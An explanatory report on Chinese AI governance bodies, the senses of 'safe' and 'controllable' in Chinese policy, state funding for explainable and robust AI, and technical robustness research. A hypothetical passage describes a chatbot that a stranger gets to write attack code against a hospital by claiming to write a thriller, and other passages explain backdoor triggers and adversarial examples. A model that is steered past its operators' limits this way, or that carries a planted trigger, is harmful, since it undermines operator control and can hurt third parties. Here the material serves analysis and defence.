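# Chinese state-funded research on AI robustness and Chinese rules on algorithms and generative AI

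## Who makes Chinese AI policy, and what "robust" and "controllable" mean

The Chinese government tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) reliable and under control in two ways. It pays universities and laboratories to study how AI systems can withstand errors and attacks, and how to make the systems' decisions understandable to people. It also requires companies to register certain algorithms with the internet regulator, pass a review before launching a chatbot, and label AI-generated content. The State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for AI in 2017, and the first binding rules aimed at algorithms took effect in 2022.

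Officials usually say the goal is AI that is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safe" and "secure", and "controllable" (可控). They can count a stop button, a censorship filter or a Chinese-made computer chip as control, and money or rules that improve one may do nothing for the other two.

### The institutions

The Communist Party sets the direction of Chinese AI policy. Its Politburo, a leadership body of about two dozen people, has held two study sessions on AI, in 2018 and April 2025, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the second session. DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy. The State Council turns the Party's priorities into national plans, supervises the ministries and can issue its own regulations.

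The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important body for companies. The Carnegie Endowment's Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, calls it the Party's main internet regulator. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes (AISIs), describes it as the country's primary online censorship office. Both descriptions are accurate. The CAC developed as a regulator of online content, and companies now also need it to review their generative AI before they can offer it to the public. According to the survey, if China ever blocked a model over safety concerns, the CAC would probably be the body to do it.

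The Ministry of Science and Technology runs large research programmes. Its expert committee on AI governance wrote a set of principles in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) gives grants for basic research, including some for explainable and robust AI. The 2024 survey compares the NSFC to the National Science Foundation in the United States because it funds safety work but does none itself.

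The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for the technology industry and houses the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is part think tank and part testing laboratory. CAICT has evaluated other organisations' AI since 2018. Its Fangsheng platform checks model outputs for problems including gender bias, violent content and breaches of "public order and morality". Companies probably take part so that they can show customers a good score.

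TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the technical documents behind the CAC's rules. It is one of many committees in the national standards system, which the market regulator oversees. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reported that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, by the regulator's count in November 2026. Of these, 49 were for particular sectors such as smart cities, and 15 technical bodies were working on those. Most of that activity has little to do with keeping AI under control, for which TC260 is the most relevant committee.

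Sheehan writes that several parts of the state compete to lead AI governance, and that creating a new institution takes a lot of bargaining among them.

### Which documents bind companies

Chinese AI policy documents range from binding rules to industry pledges that nobody enforces. The same phrase about controllable AI can appear in both, so it helps to know which kind of document a text is.

| Document | Who issues it | Example | Does it bind companies? |
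|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | State Council, Party leadership | New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) | No. It directs ministries and local governments |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law | Yes |
| Departmental rule | CAC, alone or with ministries | Rules on recommendation algorithms (2022) | Yes |
| National standard | National standards body, from committee drafts | Safety standard for generative AI services (2025) | Only if mandatory, though regulators also lean on recommended ones |
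| Framework, norms or pledge | Committees, expert groups, industry alliances | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024) | No |

The highest-ranking rules are laws, which the Standing Committee of the national legislature passes at regular sessions. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported, for instance, that on 6 November 2026 the committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China will speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation") reported that China had no dedicated national law on AI as of 4 November 2026. An official of the state planning agency had promised faster work on one the day before. The justice minister had made a similar promise about research into such legislation at the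 annual parliamentary meetings earlier that year.

In the meantime, most of companies' AI-specific duties come from departmental rules. These are based on general laws about cybersecurity and data, and the CAC can punish companies that break them. Sheehan points out that the first two sets of rules, on recommendation algorithms and on deepfakes, already required providers to conduct "safety/security evaluations". The evaluations were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed on citizens' economic and social rights, and had little to do with extreme risks from advanced AI.

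China divides its national standards into mandatory and recommended ones. Companies are formally free to ignore the recommended standards, but these become close to compulsory for chatbot providers when the CAC uses them to decide which models can enter the market. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) stresses that any model legally launched in China must first go through filing with the CAC and meet its standards.

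Drafters also seem to grow more cautious as a text gains authority. TC260's February 2024 technical guidance on testing generative AI encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception and self-improvement by AI systems, but set no tests for them. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the committee left this passage out of a draft national standard based on the guidance.

Frameworks and norms leave more room for such concerns because they place no burden on companies. TC260's voluntary Governance Framework of September 2024 covers loss of human control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about the same risk, and about abuse of open-source models, in a newer standards roadmap. The ethical norms of 2021 apply in principle to everyone who develops, supplies or uses AI. But *Ethical Norms for New Generation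 Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opens by noting that the document has no enforcement provisions or punishments. Industry pledges carry even less authority. One example is a Chinese AI alliance's draft, published in DigiChina's *Translation*, whose signatories would ensure that their systems run "securely/safely, reliably, and controllably".

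Even a weak policy document can matter, because the top leadership may later back its demands. The 2021 norms, which Sheehan notes were soft law from a single ministry, included the demand that AI always remain under human control. Two years later, President Xi Jinping put nearly the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative, though they still placed no obligation on companies.

### What robustness means

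Robustness is a technical property that describes how well a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or chosen by an attacker. Suppose a car has an image classifier, a program that sorts images by what they show, and it correctly identifies 99 out of 100 traffic signs in clear daylight photographs. Its robustness is how much of that accuracy it keeps when the photographs change in any of those ways.

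Rain, dirt on the lens or a cheap sensor adds noise to an image. Because nobody chose this noise, engineers can add similar noise to a large set of test images and measure the average error rate.

An attacker does choose. By changing many pixels very slightly, or by putting a few stickers on the sign, a person can make the program read "stop" as a speed limit while a human driver sees nothing odd. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. They define robustness against it as a worst case. Write *x* for the image as a list of numbers, *y* for the correct label and *f* for the classifier. Then *f* is robust at *x*, within a budget ε, if

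f(x + δ) = y for every change δ in which no single number moves by more than ε.

The word "every" makes this much harder to satisfy than the test for noise. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. A very simple classifier might multiply each number by a weight, with all weights the same size but some positive and some negative, and add up the results. Random changes of size ε mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 388 (the square root of 150,528) times ε times the size of the weight. An attacker who knows the weights can change every number in the harmful direction, shifting the total by 150,528 times ε times the size of the weight. Real classifiers are far more complicated, but the arithmetic suggests why a change too small to notice can flip the answer of a program that works well in rain.

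Unfamiliar data are a different problem. Suppose the car meets a type of temporary roadworks sign that was absent from its training images. Even if the photograph is sharp and nobody is attacking the system, the program has no suitable category for the sign. A good system should report low confidence or hand over to the driver, but a low score on adversarial examples is little help in predicting whether it will.

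Someone attacking a chatbot rewords a request, for example by placing it in a story, instead of slightly changing pixels. The three cases still apply, but the formula does not, because there is no agreed way to measure how small a change to a sentence is.

The Chinese government's expert committee has treated robustness as part of control since at least 2019. Its governance principles from that year, available in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), list the call to "improve the robustness and tamper-resistance of AI" under the heading "Secure/safe and controllable", along with transparency, explainability and traceability.

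### Safety, security and three kinds of control

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to say "safety" when they worry about accidents or what a system might do by itself, and "security" when they worry about hostile people or threats to the state. Sheehan writes that in discussions of AI, *anquan* can cover extreme risks from advanced systems, the cybersecurity of models, and "content security" for sensitive political topics. Translators have to write "safety/security" or guess which is meant, and they sometimes guess differently. DigiChina's translators rendered one stock phrase as "secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2018, but when Xi used the phrase again in 2025, CSET's translators rendered it in terms of safety.

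Context sometimes shows what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. Sheehan notes that this call appeared near passages on food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity, and that the Party covered content from generative AI in a separate section. He concludes that the drafters had large-scale threats to the public in mind, although he could not tell which ones.

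"Controllable" needs more care, because it has at least three meanings.

Human control means that a system obeys its operators and that they can stop it. The 2021 norms give people "the right to terminate AI system operations at any time". At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi asked for AI that is secure, controllable and always under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). This meaning is the closest to what researchers outside China call "AI safety".

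Political control means that a system's outputs and social effects stay within limits that the Party sets. The 2025 safety standard for generative AI lists 31 risks, and China Media Project notes that violations of "core socialist values" come first. China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and gave only statements about the government's efforts to protect the traditions of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some and added praise for official policy. Political control can also mean using AI to manage what people say online. After a Politburo session on internet governance in November 2025, CSET's translators judged in *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025) that Xi saw AI more as a help than as a threat to the Party's hold on the Chinese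 internet.

National control means that the country does not depend on foreign technology that others could withhold or tamper with. The idea is older than the current wave of AI. Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021), a study of Chinese telecommunications policy, describes industry ministry leaders arguing that foreign networks tend not to be "controllable" and that China therefore had to build networks that were "independent and controllable". The usual Chinese phrase is 自主可控. DigiChina's editor explains the first half, 自主, as freedom from problematic foreign dependence or interference.

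One speech can use "controllable" in more than one of these senses. In the official summary of the April 2025 Politburo session, which CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates, Xi first asks for "autonomously controllable" AI hardware and software in a passage about advanced chips. Later, in a passage about risk warnings and emergency response, he wants to "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI". The first passage is about national control. The second is less clear. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI remark in DigiChina's forum that Xi named no particular technology or danger. The passage could therefore cover human control, political control or both.

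Analysts disagree about which meaning dominates. Sheehan thinks that for years the leadership's formula referred mainly to national security and sovereign control, and that real concern about advanced AI has grown since 2023. China Media Project warns against taking this as a sign of much agreement with foreign researchers, noting that ten of the seventeen companies behind a Chinese AI safety pledge of December 2024 also contributed to the 2025 standard, which includes political tests. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Sheehan draws mostly on research papers, speeches and Party decisions, whereas China Media Project looks at what a company must do to get a chatbot approved. Up to mid-2025, at least, a regulator enforced political control, while human control appeared mainly in texts without legal force.

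### A chatbot that passes two tests out of three

A Chinese company might run a chatbot on its own servers with Chinese chips. The chatbot might refuse every question on a banned political topic, however the user phrases it, but still write working code for an attack on a hospital's computers if the user claims to be writing a thriller.

National control is intact here, since no foreign supplier can cut the company off. Political control is also intact, if measured by the banned topics. It is better to keep the term "political control" for limits on opinion, information and collective action. An attack on a hospital could also be said to break political limits because it threatens public order, and the 2025 standard does include "endangering national security" among its risks. But if political control included such attacks, it would cover every serious harm and the term would stop being useful.

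Human control is harder to judge. The company can shut the service down whenever it likes, as the 2021 norms require. The chatbot is also under human control in the literal sense that it does what a human asks, but here that human is a stranger who got it to answer requests the company wanted it to refuse. A sensible test of human control therefore has to cover both whether the operators can stop the system and whether their limits hold when somebody tries to get round them. This chatbot fails the second part because it isn't robust against deliberate attack.

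Robustness should not be confused with any of the three kinds of control, as the same example shows. A training method that keeps a model refusing when users try to trick it may work equally well on requests for malware and requests for an essay on Taiwanese democracy. Whoever operates or regulates the model decides what it refuses. State-funded research on robustness can therefore serve human control, political control or both, and readers can rarely tell which from the grant title alone.

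Some Chinese tests also mix the two. FlagEval, a platform of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has a "Safety and values" category. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, it includes checks for help with cyberattacks and crime, and also for content that is "harmful to the national image" or that "maliciously slanders the CCP". A single score across such checks would hide the imagined chatbot's weakness.

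Conversely, a model can keep its political limits even when its developer cannot switch it off. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its R1 model, the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that DeepSeek cannot switch off. China Media Project obtained an answer from R1 through an outside provider, OpenRouter, and it still reflected the political limits. Retraining might remove them.

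### The 2017 plan

The State Council released the New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan is mostly about growth: China was to become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Control is a smaller but recurring theme (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

The plan opens by listing possible harms to employment, privacy, law and international norms, and effects on economic security and social stability. Officials were therefore to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". By 2025 the country was to have a first set of AI laws and regulations and "AI security assessment and control capabilities". Under a later section, regulators were to supervise the design and use of AI systems, set up early warning and testing, and pay attention to how complex and interpretable a system is. They were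 to focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

The State Council did not define "controllable", and the text gives some support to all three meanings. The State Council's complaint that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips reflects a concern with national control. Its concern for stability reflects an interest in political control, and it also wanted to use AI to maintain stability, with systems that "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". It wrote least about human control. It called for an ethical framework for collaboration between people and computers, and for international work on "robot alienation", but did not explain what that work would involve.

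China only partly met the 2025 target. The CAC had issued binding rules by then, but Caixin's report shows that China still had no dedicated AI law almost a year after the deadline. The plan's research goals were more specific. They included machine learning that people can interpret and that generalises well beyond its training data, and tools to evaluate the security of algorithms. The State Council made the Ministry of Science and Technology responsible for carrying out the major research projects and told NSFC to strengthen research across disciplines and support "free exploration" in AI.

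## State grants for explainable, robust and controllable AI

NSFC's Major Research Program on Explainable and Generalizable Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Methods closely matches the research goals of the 2017 plan. NSFC publishes a guide to each annual round, with the topics, grant amounts and rules for applicants. Other calls from NSFC and the city of Shanghai address safety or control more directly but provide less money. A larger national programme does not publish its topics.

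### What NSFC wants researchers to find out

A model is explainable if people can follow why it gave a particular answer. In their edition of NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects* (2023), CSET's translators note that 通用, the word translated as "generalizable", also appears in the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence. The word therefore suggests methods that serve many purposes, not only models that perform well on new data.

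NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) opens with the weaknesses of deep learning, the technique of training many-layered networks on examples. It lists poor robustness first, then poor explainability and heavy dependence on data. The 2023 list was the same. NSFC also gives the programme a strategic purpose, to support China's "dominant" position in international competition in science and technology. This is a goal of national strength, which overlaps with national control but is different, because a country can lead a field and still buy its chips abroad.

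The first of the programme's three core questions is why deep learning works. NSFC wants a theory of what networks can represent, how much worse they do on new data than on training data, and whether training settles on a good solution. It also wants to know why results depend so much on hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training.

The second question is how to build better methods by combining rules with learning. A diagnostic program might use both doctors' written rules and patterns from patient records, so that it needs fewer labelled examples and a doctor can check its reasoning. The third question is how to use such methods in physics, chemistry and other sciences.

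None of this is directly about supervising or stopping an AI system. The word "controllable" appears in the 2023 guide, but in a purely numerical sense unrelated to human, political or national control. NSFC asked for "controllable accuracy" in encrypted computation and complained of the "uncontrollability of errors" when AI solves equations.

### Who can apply, and for how much

The grants come in three sizes. Cultivation projects (培育项目) are small and exploratory. Key support projects go to teams that already have results and links with industry or other users. Integration projects are the largest and combine several lines of work. In 2025, cultivation projects lasted three years and the other two kinds lasted four.

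Applicants must hold a senior professional title and have experience of basic research. Postdoctoral researchers, students and anyone without an NSFC-registered host institution cannot apply. A cultivation or key support project can have at most two partner institutions, and an integration project can have at most four.

NSFC lists the research directions, but applicants write their own titles, goals and budgets. They must explain how the project fits a listed direction and how it would contribute to the programme's aims. NSFC gives priority to original research that develops new AI methods or spreads their use in science, and its selection principles do not mention safety.

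The 2026 figures come from NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026), one of the summaries of Chinese funding calls that the university's research office writes for staff. All sums in the table are in millions of yuan (RMB), and the totals come from multiplying NSFC's planned numbers.

| Round | Cultivation projects | Key support projects | Integration projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
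| 2023 | 25–30 at 0.8 | 6–8 at 3 | None | 38–48 |
| 2025 | About 15 at 0.4 | About 6 at 3 | About 3 at 8–12 | 48–60 |
| 2026 | None listed | About 5 at 2 | About 4 at 3–5 | 22–30 |

The 2025 round therefore comes to roughly $7 to 8 million over three to four years, at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. At least half of the money was for the three integration projects. A cultivation project got about RMB 133,000 ($18,500) a year, half of what NSFC had offered in 2023.

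By 2026 the programme no longer offered small grants. NSFC had reserved them for "strongly exploratory" work, so an unusual idea about robustness would have had its best chance there. The change may only mean that the programme is maturing, since it makes sense to start with many cheap experiments and later concentrate on those that did well.

NSFC awards somewhat more than RMB 30 billion a year in grants across all fields of science. The 2025 round costs about RMB 12.5 to 15.5 million in each of its first three years, or about 0.05% of that total.

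That comparison is rough. Rounds overlap, so in 2026 NSFC was paying for the 2023 and 2025 projects at once, at a cost of perhaps RMB 24 to 30 million. The guides' figures also cover only direct costs, such as equipment, operating expenses and labour, and exclude overheads paid to host institutions. More important, NSFC also funds AI through its ordinary grants, for which researchers propose their own topics. Work on a new defence against adversarial examples, for instance, can be funded that way and not appear in this programme's figures.

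The other NSFC programmes are a fairer comparison. NYU Shanghai lists amounts for five of the seventeen major research plans open in 2026, and the amount for explainable AI is the smallest. The quantum measurement plan totals about RMB 33 million and the intelligent software plan almost RMB 49 million.

### Robustness in the aims and in the projects

Robustness had a modest place in NSFC's 2023 list of fundable projects, although NSFC puts poor robustness first among the problems. The first direction for small grants included "robustness and stability theory" for several kinds of network, including the transformers behind modern chatbots. Another direction, on privacy, covered attacks and defences involving adversarial examples and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that somebody plants during training. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary signs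 correctly but read any sign with a small yellow square on it as "speed limit 100".

NSFC did not say how it would divide the money among the directions. If it had spread 25 to 30 small grants evenly over all ten, the direction that included adversarial examples and backdoors would have received two or three grants, worth about RMB 2 million in all. That direction also covered encryption and several other subjects.

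The word "robustness" appears once in the 2025 directions, in reference to geometric grids. Engineers simulating something like the airflow around a wing first divide the space into many small cells, and a badly shaped cell can spoil the calculation. NSFC wanted more robust grids. This goal is unrelated to whether an attacker can fool a classifier.

Most of the seventeen directions concern either the theory and design of models or AI for science and engineering. In the first group, NSFC included "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to do well on new ones after much more training. It also included loss spikes, when a model's errors jump partway through training, and the ability of large models to reason in several steps. The second group includes nuclear fusion, virtual cells, rare diseases, and proteins that tolerate extreme heat or acidity.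 One of the three integration projects was to develop two or three new structural metals, and it could receive up to a fifth of the round's money.

Explainability did better than robustness in these grants, though the explanations serve different purposes. NSFC wanted models that make explainable diagnoses of rare diseases. This helps human control, because a doctor who can see which symptoms and genes led to a diagnosis can more easily overrule it. In the project on chemical reactions, researchers were to use explainable AI to learn how the reactions work. They might learn a lot about the catalyst without becoming better at supervising an AI system.

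The 2026 directions listed by NYU Shanghai focus more on science, including quantum physics, aircraft engines and stellarators (machines that confine hot plasma for fusion). Two deal with the theory or design of neural networks. None of the eleven titles mentions robustness or explainability, although a title can omit much of what a project does. *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (University of Marburg, 2026) similarly describes a recent NSFC call as part of a long-term effort to embed AI across scientific disciplines, with fairly modest sums for each project.

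### Could theory make models more robust anyway?

A defender of the programme could reply that counting the word "robustness" is a poor way to judge it. Nobody fully understands why networks fail on unusual inputs, and a good theory of how they learn might do more to prevent those failures than another ten defences that attackers break within months.

In the 2025 guide, the research direction on basic theory includes "out-of-distribution detection", which means noticing that an input is unlike anything in the training data. A self-driving car needs this ability when it encounters an unfamiliar roadworks sign. Another direction combines deep learning with formal logic to make AI systems more reliable. It focuses on mathematics, where a computer can check each step of a proof.

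There is also a mathematical link between theory and resistance to attack. Suppose a classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the highest. For a certain photograph, "stop" beats the runner-up by a margin *m*. Suppose too that changing the photograph by an amount *d* can never move any score by more than *L* times *d*. The worst an attacker can do is to lower the score for "stop" by *Ld* and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, which closes the gap by 2*Ld*. The answer is therefore safe against every change with

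d < m / (2L).

With a margin of 0.4 and an *L* of 2, no change to the input smaller than 0.1 can alter the answer. Theorists also use the margin and *L*, which limits how sharply a network's output can vary, to estimate how well the network will do on new data, so progress on either problem can help with the other.

But it does not do so automatically. For large networks, the *L* that researchers can prove is usually so large that the guaranteed distance is almost zero. Most work on generalization also concerns average error on new data that resembles the training data, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case, so researchers have to adapt the theory to attacks. NSFC required applicants to explain how their work served the programme's aims, so some of the 2025 projects may well do this, but applicants could also win a grant by improving sample efficiency, which means learning from fewer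 examples.

The programme, then, is better described as basic AI research from which robustness may benefit than as a robustness programme.

### Calls that name safety or control

NSFC used much more direct language in a special programme at the end of 2024. NYU Shanghai's *2024 NSFC Special Program "Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence"* (2024) lists "inadequate governance and safety frameworks", high costs and a shortage of data among the problems that led to the call. NSFC planned to spend RMB 35 million on 10 to 15 projects running from January 2025 to December 2026.

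Applicants had to choose one of twelve topics, and three of these concern governance and security:

- how to evaluate trustworthy interaction between people and machines
- the theoretical foundations of "intrinsic security and controllability" in models
- methods for recognising AI-generated content and for aligning it with ethical values

"Intrinsic" security usually means protection built into a system's design. If a separate program checks a chatbot's answers for forbidden words, the protection is external, and a copy of the model without that program lacks it. A model with intrinsic security would itself decline to produce forbidden answers. This would be valuable for human control because the protection might survive copying.

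This work would be just as valuable for political control, since "ethical values" can include the "core socialist values" that the 2025 standard puts first. Before this call, NSFC had already funded work on value alignment, the attempt to make models act in line with human values. National control was part of the programme too, since NSFC wanted to promote the testing of domestic software and hardware.

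With 10 to 15 projects across twelve topics, each topic probably got about one. At RMB 2 to 3 million per project, the three safety topics would have received RMB 6 to 9 million in total, or around $1 million. NSFC may have favoured some topics over others, so this is only a guess at the scale.

The special programme might also help explain why robustness faded from the 2025 guide. Once NSFC had a separate call on model security, it had less need to cover the subject in its main programme. The special programme came out in November 2024, two months before the guide, which fits this explanation, but NSFC has not given this reason.

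Some relevant work appears under headings that have little to do with AI safety. For example, NSFC's 2026 plan on intelligent software includes formal verification for systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program always meets a stated requirement, such as that a robot arm never moves while a person is inside its cage. If researchers could do this for systems that contain neural networks, it would contribute more directly to human control than most of the research the explainable AI programme funds.

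### Shanghai pays for autonomy too

In April 2025 Shanghai's science and technology commission and the Shanghai AI Laboratory opened a programme on large models. According to NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research* (2025), each technical project received RMB 500,000 for one year, and each of nine directions could have up to two projects, for a maximum of RMB 9 million before any further awards. One project in each direction could receive another RMB 1 million if the evaluators rated it excellent.

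Two directions are close to AI safety research. One is "traceable" models, whose statements a user can trace to their sources. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, its developer could find the faulty text. The other is identifying AI-generated images, sound and text, and working out which model made them. Regulators need such techniques to enforce labelling rules, so this research supports the state's oversight of online content as well as protecting people from fraud.

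Several of the other directions aim to make AI more independent. One covers models that evolve autonomously in changing environments, alone or together. Another is meant to help AI agents plan long tasks and reach "a higher level of autonomy". A third covers robots that teach themselves new skills. None of the published objectives includes a way for operators to interrupt such a system or check what it has learned.

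Shanghai included autonomy in the stated goals but left oversight to the researchers' discretion. That doesn't make the research reckless, since one-year projects funded at RMB 500,000 are unlikely to produce an agent that nobody can stop, and a team working on long-term planning may study oversight without being told to.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory also has more say over the work than NSFC normally does. After the selection, it negotiates deliverables, indicators and assessment methods with each team, and a team that cannot reach agreement loses the grant. The laboratory could use these negotiations to ask for a safety test in every project on autonomous agents.

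### The national programme behind a login

The National Science and Technology Major Program on Next-Generation AI may matter more than any of these calls, but it is the hardest to judge. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025) announced that researchers could apply through the city from 7 to 30 November 2025. It explained which documents they needed and stated that foreign scientists working at mainland institutions could lead projects, but it did not give research topics or funding amounts.

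The 2026 round opened in June. According to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), applicants must log in to see the full guide. Under the public rules, each project can have up to five sub-projects and ten institutions, whereas NSFC's largest AI grants allow four partner institutions. Every project must cover all the evaluation indicators in the guide, which leaves researchers less freedom than NSFC's rules do. Project leaders must spend at least six months a year on the work, and anyone who already leads a project in this programme or in the national key research programme cannot apply to lead another.

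No public information shows whether any of the indicators concern robustness or an operator's ability to stop a system. A guide with a strong safety section would change the overall assessment considerably, as would a large programme without one.

### How much China spends on AI safety research

Nobody has published a reliable total for these grants. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reported in October that the available figures do not list AI safety funding separately.

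The public calls allow a rough estimate of state funding for AI safety research, but the total depends almost entirely on which research is counted. A strict count includes only the three safety topics in NSFC's special programme and the two Shanghai directions closest to safety, which together come to about RMB 8 to 11 million, or a little more with Shanghai's follow-up grants. A generous count assumes that better theory helps safety and includes all of the 2025 round for explainable AI, the whole special programme and all of Shanghai's technical projects. This comes to RMB 92 to 104 million, about ten times as much, but includes research on new metals and virtual cells.

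Both counts leave out the national major programme, NSFC's ordinary grants and the regular budgets of state laboratories, so the true figure for safety research could be well above the strict count and possibly above the generous one. Chinese experts have discussed setting a minimum level of spending on AI safety research. Under the definition used for the generous count, work on catalysts could count towards that minimum, so they would first have to agree on a definition.

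For comparison, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs an international fund called the Alignment Project. It had £27 million (about $35 million) for alignment research alone when it announced its first 60 grants, compared with little more than $1 million in the strict count for China. But the British fund also draws on companies, charities and other governments, and the same money pays for more research in China. The comparison therefore shows only that China has announced no public fund for alignment on that scale. It may still spend a lot on alignment under other names.

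Research output is some evidence that the state funds work on AI safety. EconoTimes cites a count by Concordia AI of 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Concordia identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored roughly one paper in ten. Someone must fund these researchers, but many are professors on university salaries, and a paper on attacks against chatbots may require little beyond a student's time and some computing.

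Researchers outside such institutions are much worse off. Nick Corvino argued in ChinaTalk in 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Charity seems to do little to fill the gap. Chinese donors gave about RMB 14.6 billion to scientific research in 2023, but the statistics do not show whether any of it went to AI safety. Foreign charities must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account.

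State grants do not reach independent researchers either, because NSFC requires a registered host institution and a senior title. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI) reported in *A Handful of Elite Universities Have Dominated China's Basic Science Funding* (2026) that roughly 40 universities receive about half the money in NSFC's "Key Programs", a separate type of grant that is larger, prestigious and covers all the sciences. Researchers need a grant to get tenure, and only 4% of those with NSFC funding have ever changed institution. None of the public calls mentions loss of control, so a young scientist at one of these universities who wants to work on it would have to fit it under a heading such as "intrinsic security" or wait for a senior colleague to apply.

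## What state-funded robustness research studies and has found

NSFC's funding guides contain little about robustness, but researchers with NSFC grants study it closely. Jin Long, Chen Liangming, Zhang Qiangqiang and colleagues (2026) survey the subject in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Engineering Systems*, a review in NSFC's journal. They based it on discussions at the 409th Shuangqing Forum, one of NSFC's strategy meetings with scientists. It covers neural networks that help run factories, power grids and cars, and does not discuss what chatbots may say.

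### The robustness gap

Jin and colleagues use the term "robustness gap" for the difference between the reliability that safety-critical engineering needs and what deep networks deliver. They write that 95% accuracy is excellent in ordinary image and language tasks, but engineers often need more than 99.9999% in aerospace or self-driving cars. In a million decisions, a system with 95% accuracy makes 50,000 mistakes, while one with 99.9999% accuracy makes one.

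Testing alone can hardly establish that a system fails less than once in a million cases. Even if the system makes no mistakes during testing, engineers need about three million independent test cases to be 95% confident of this, and the cases must resemble the conditions the system will meet in use. Makers of traditional engineering products rely on formal verification and safety certification, whereas most developers of deep networks run a limited set of tests and have no mathematical bound on the errors.

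The disturbances are different too. Sensors age, moving parts wear out and motors cause electromagnetic interference, and nobody can model all of this precisely. A network may also give an answer that violates conservation of energy, which no engineer would accept, however high the network's average score. Sometimes the best response to a disturbance is to stop. A self-driving car that meets a snowstorm it can't handle should find a safe place to park, and being able to do that is worth much more than a slightly better score at driving through snow.

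Most mathematical work on robustness assumes an attacker who changes the input by at most a small amount ε, so it does not cover these conditions, such as a camera that drops frames or two sensors whose clocks disagree. The review cites a 2024 proof by Zhang and Sun that, even under the usual assumptions, there is a limit to the accuracy anyone can guarantee when categories overlap. For instance, some blurred photographs could show either a 3 or an 8, and no amount of training will make a classifier right about all of them.

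### Why networks fail on small changes

One cause is the large number of inputs, since tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up. Another is that training for accuracy alone rewards networks for learning any pattern that helps, including textures that people ignore or cannot see. People recognise a cat mainly by its shape, but convolutional image classifiers, a common type, depend heavily on local texture, which an attacker can alter without changing the shape.

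Robustness can also conflict with ordinary accuracy, as Tsipras and colleagues proved for a simple setting in 2019. Suppose a program has to sort objects into classes A and B, using one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue is +1 to indicate A or −1 to indicate B, and is right 95% of the time. Each weak clue averages +0.03 for A and −0.03 for B, but has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it is almost useless on its own. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the average falls on the correct side of zero 99.9% of the time.

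A program trained only for accuracy will therefore use the weak clues. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 moves the weak clues' average from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the program wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong clue still works, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1. The designer has to choose between a program that is 99.9% accurate only when it isn't attacked and one that stays 95% accurate under attack.

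Bigger networks do not reliably resolve this conflict. Jin and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, for one kind of two-class problem, the conflict can disappear only if the network grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They also cite experiments in which robustness improved much more slowly once networks passed a certain size. Extra layers can help or hurt, depending on how engineers set the network's starting values.

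### Training on attacked examples

The review counts adversarial training among the most effective defences. Engineers attack their own network while they train it, and teach it to give the correct answer anyway. In symbols, they look for

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

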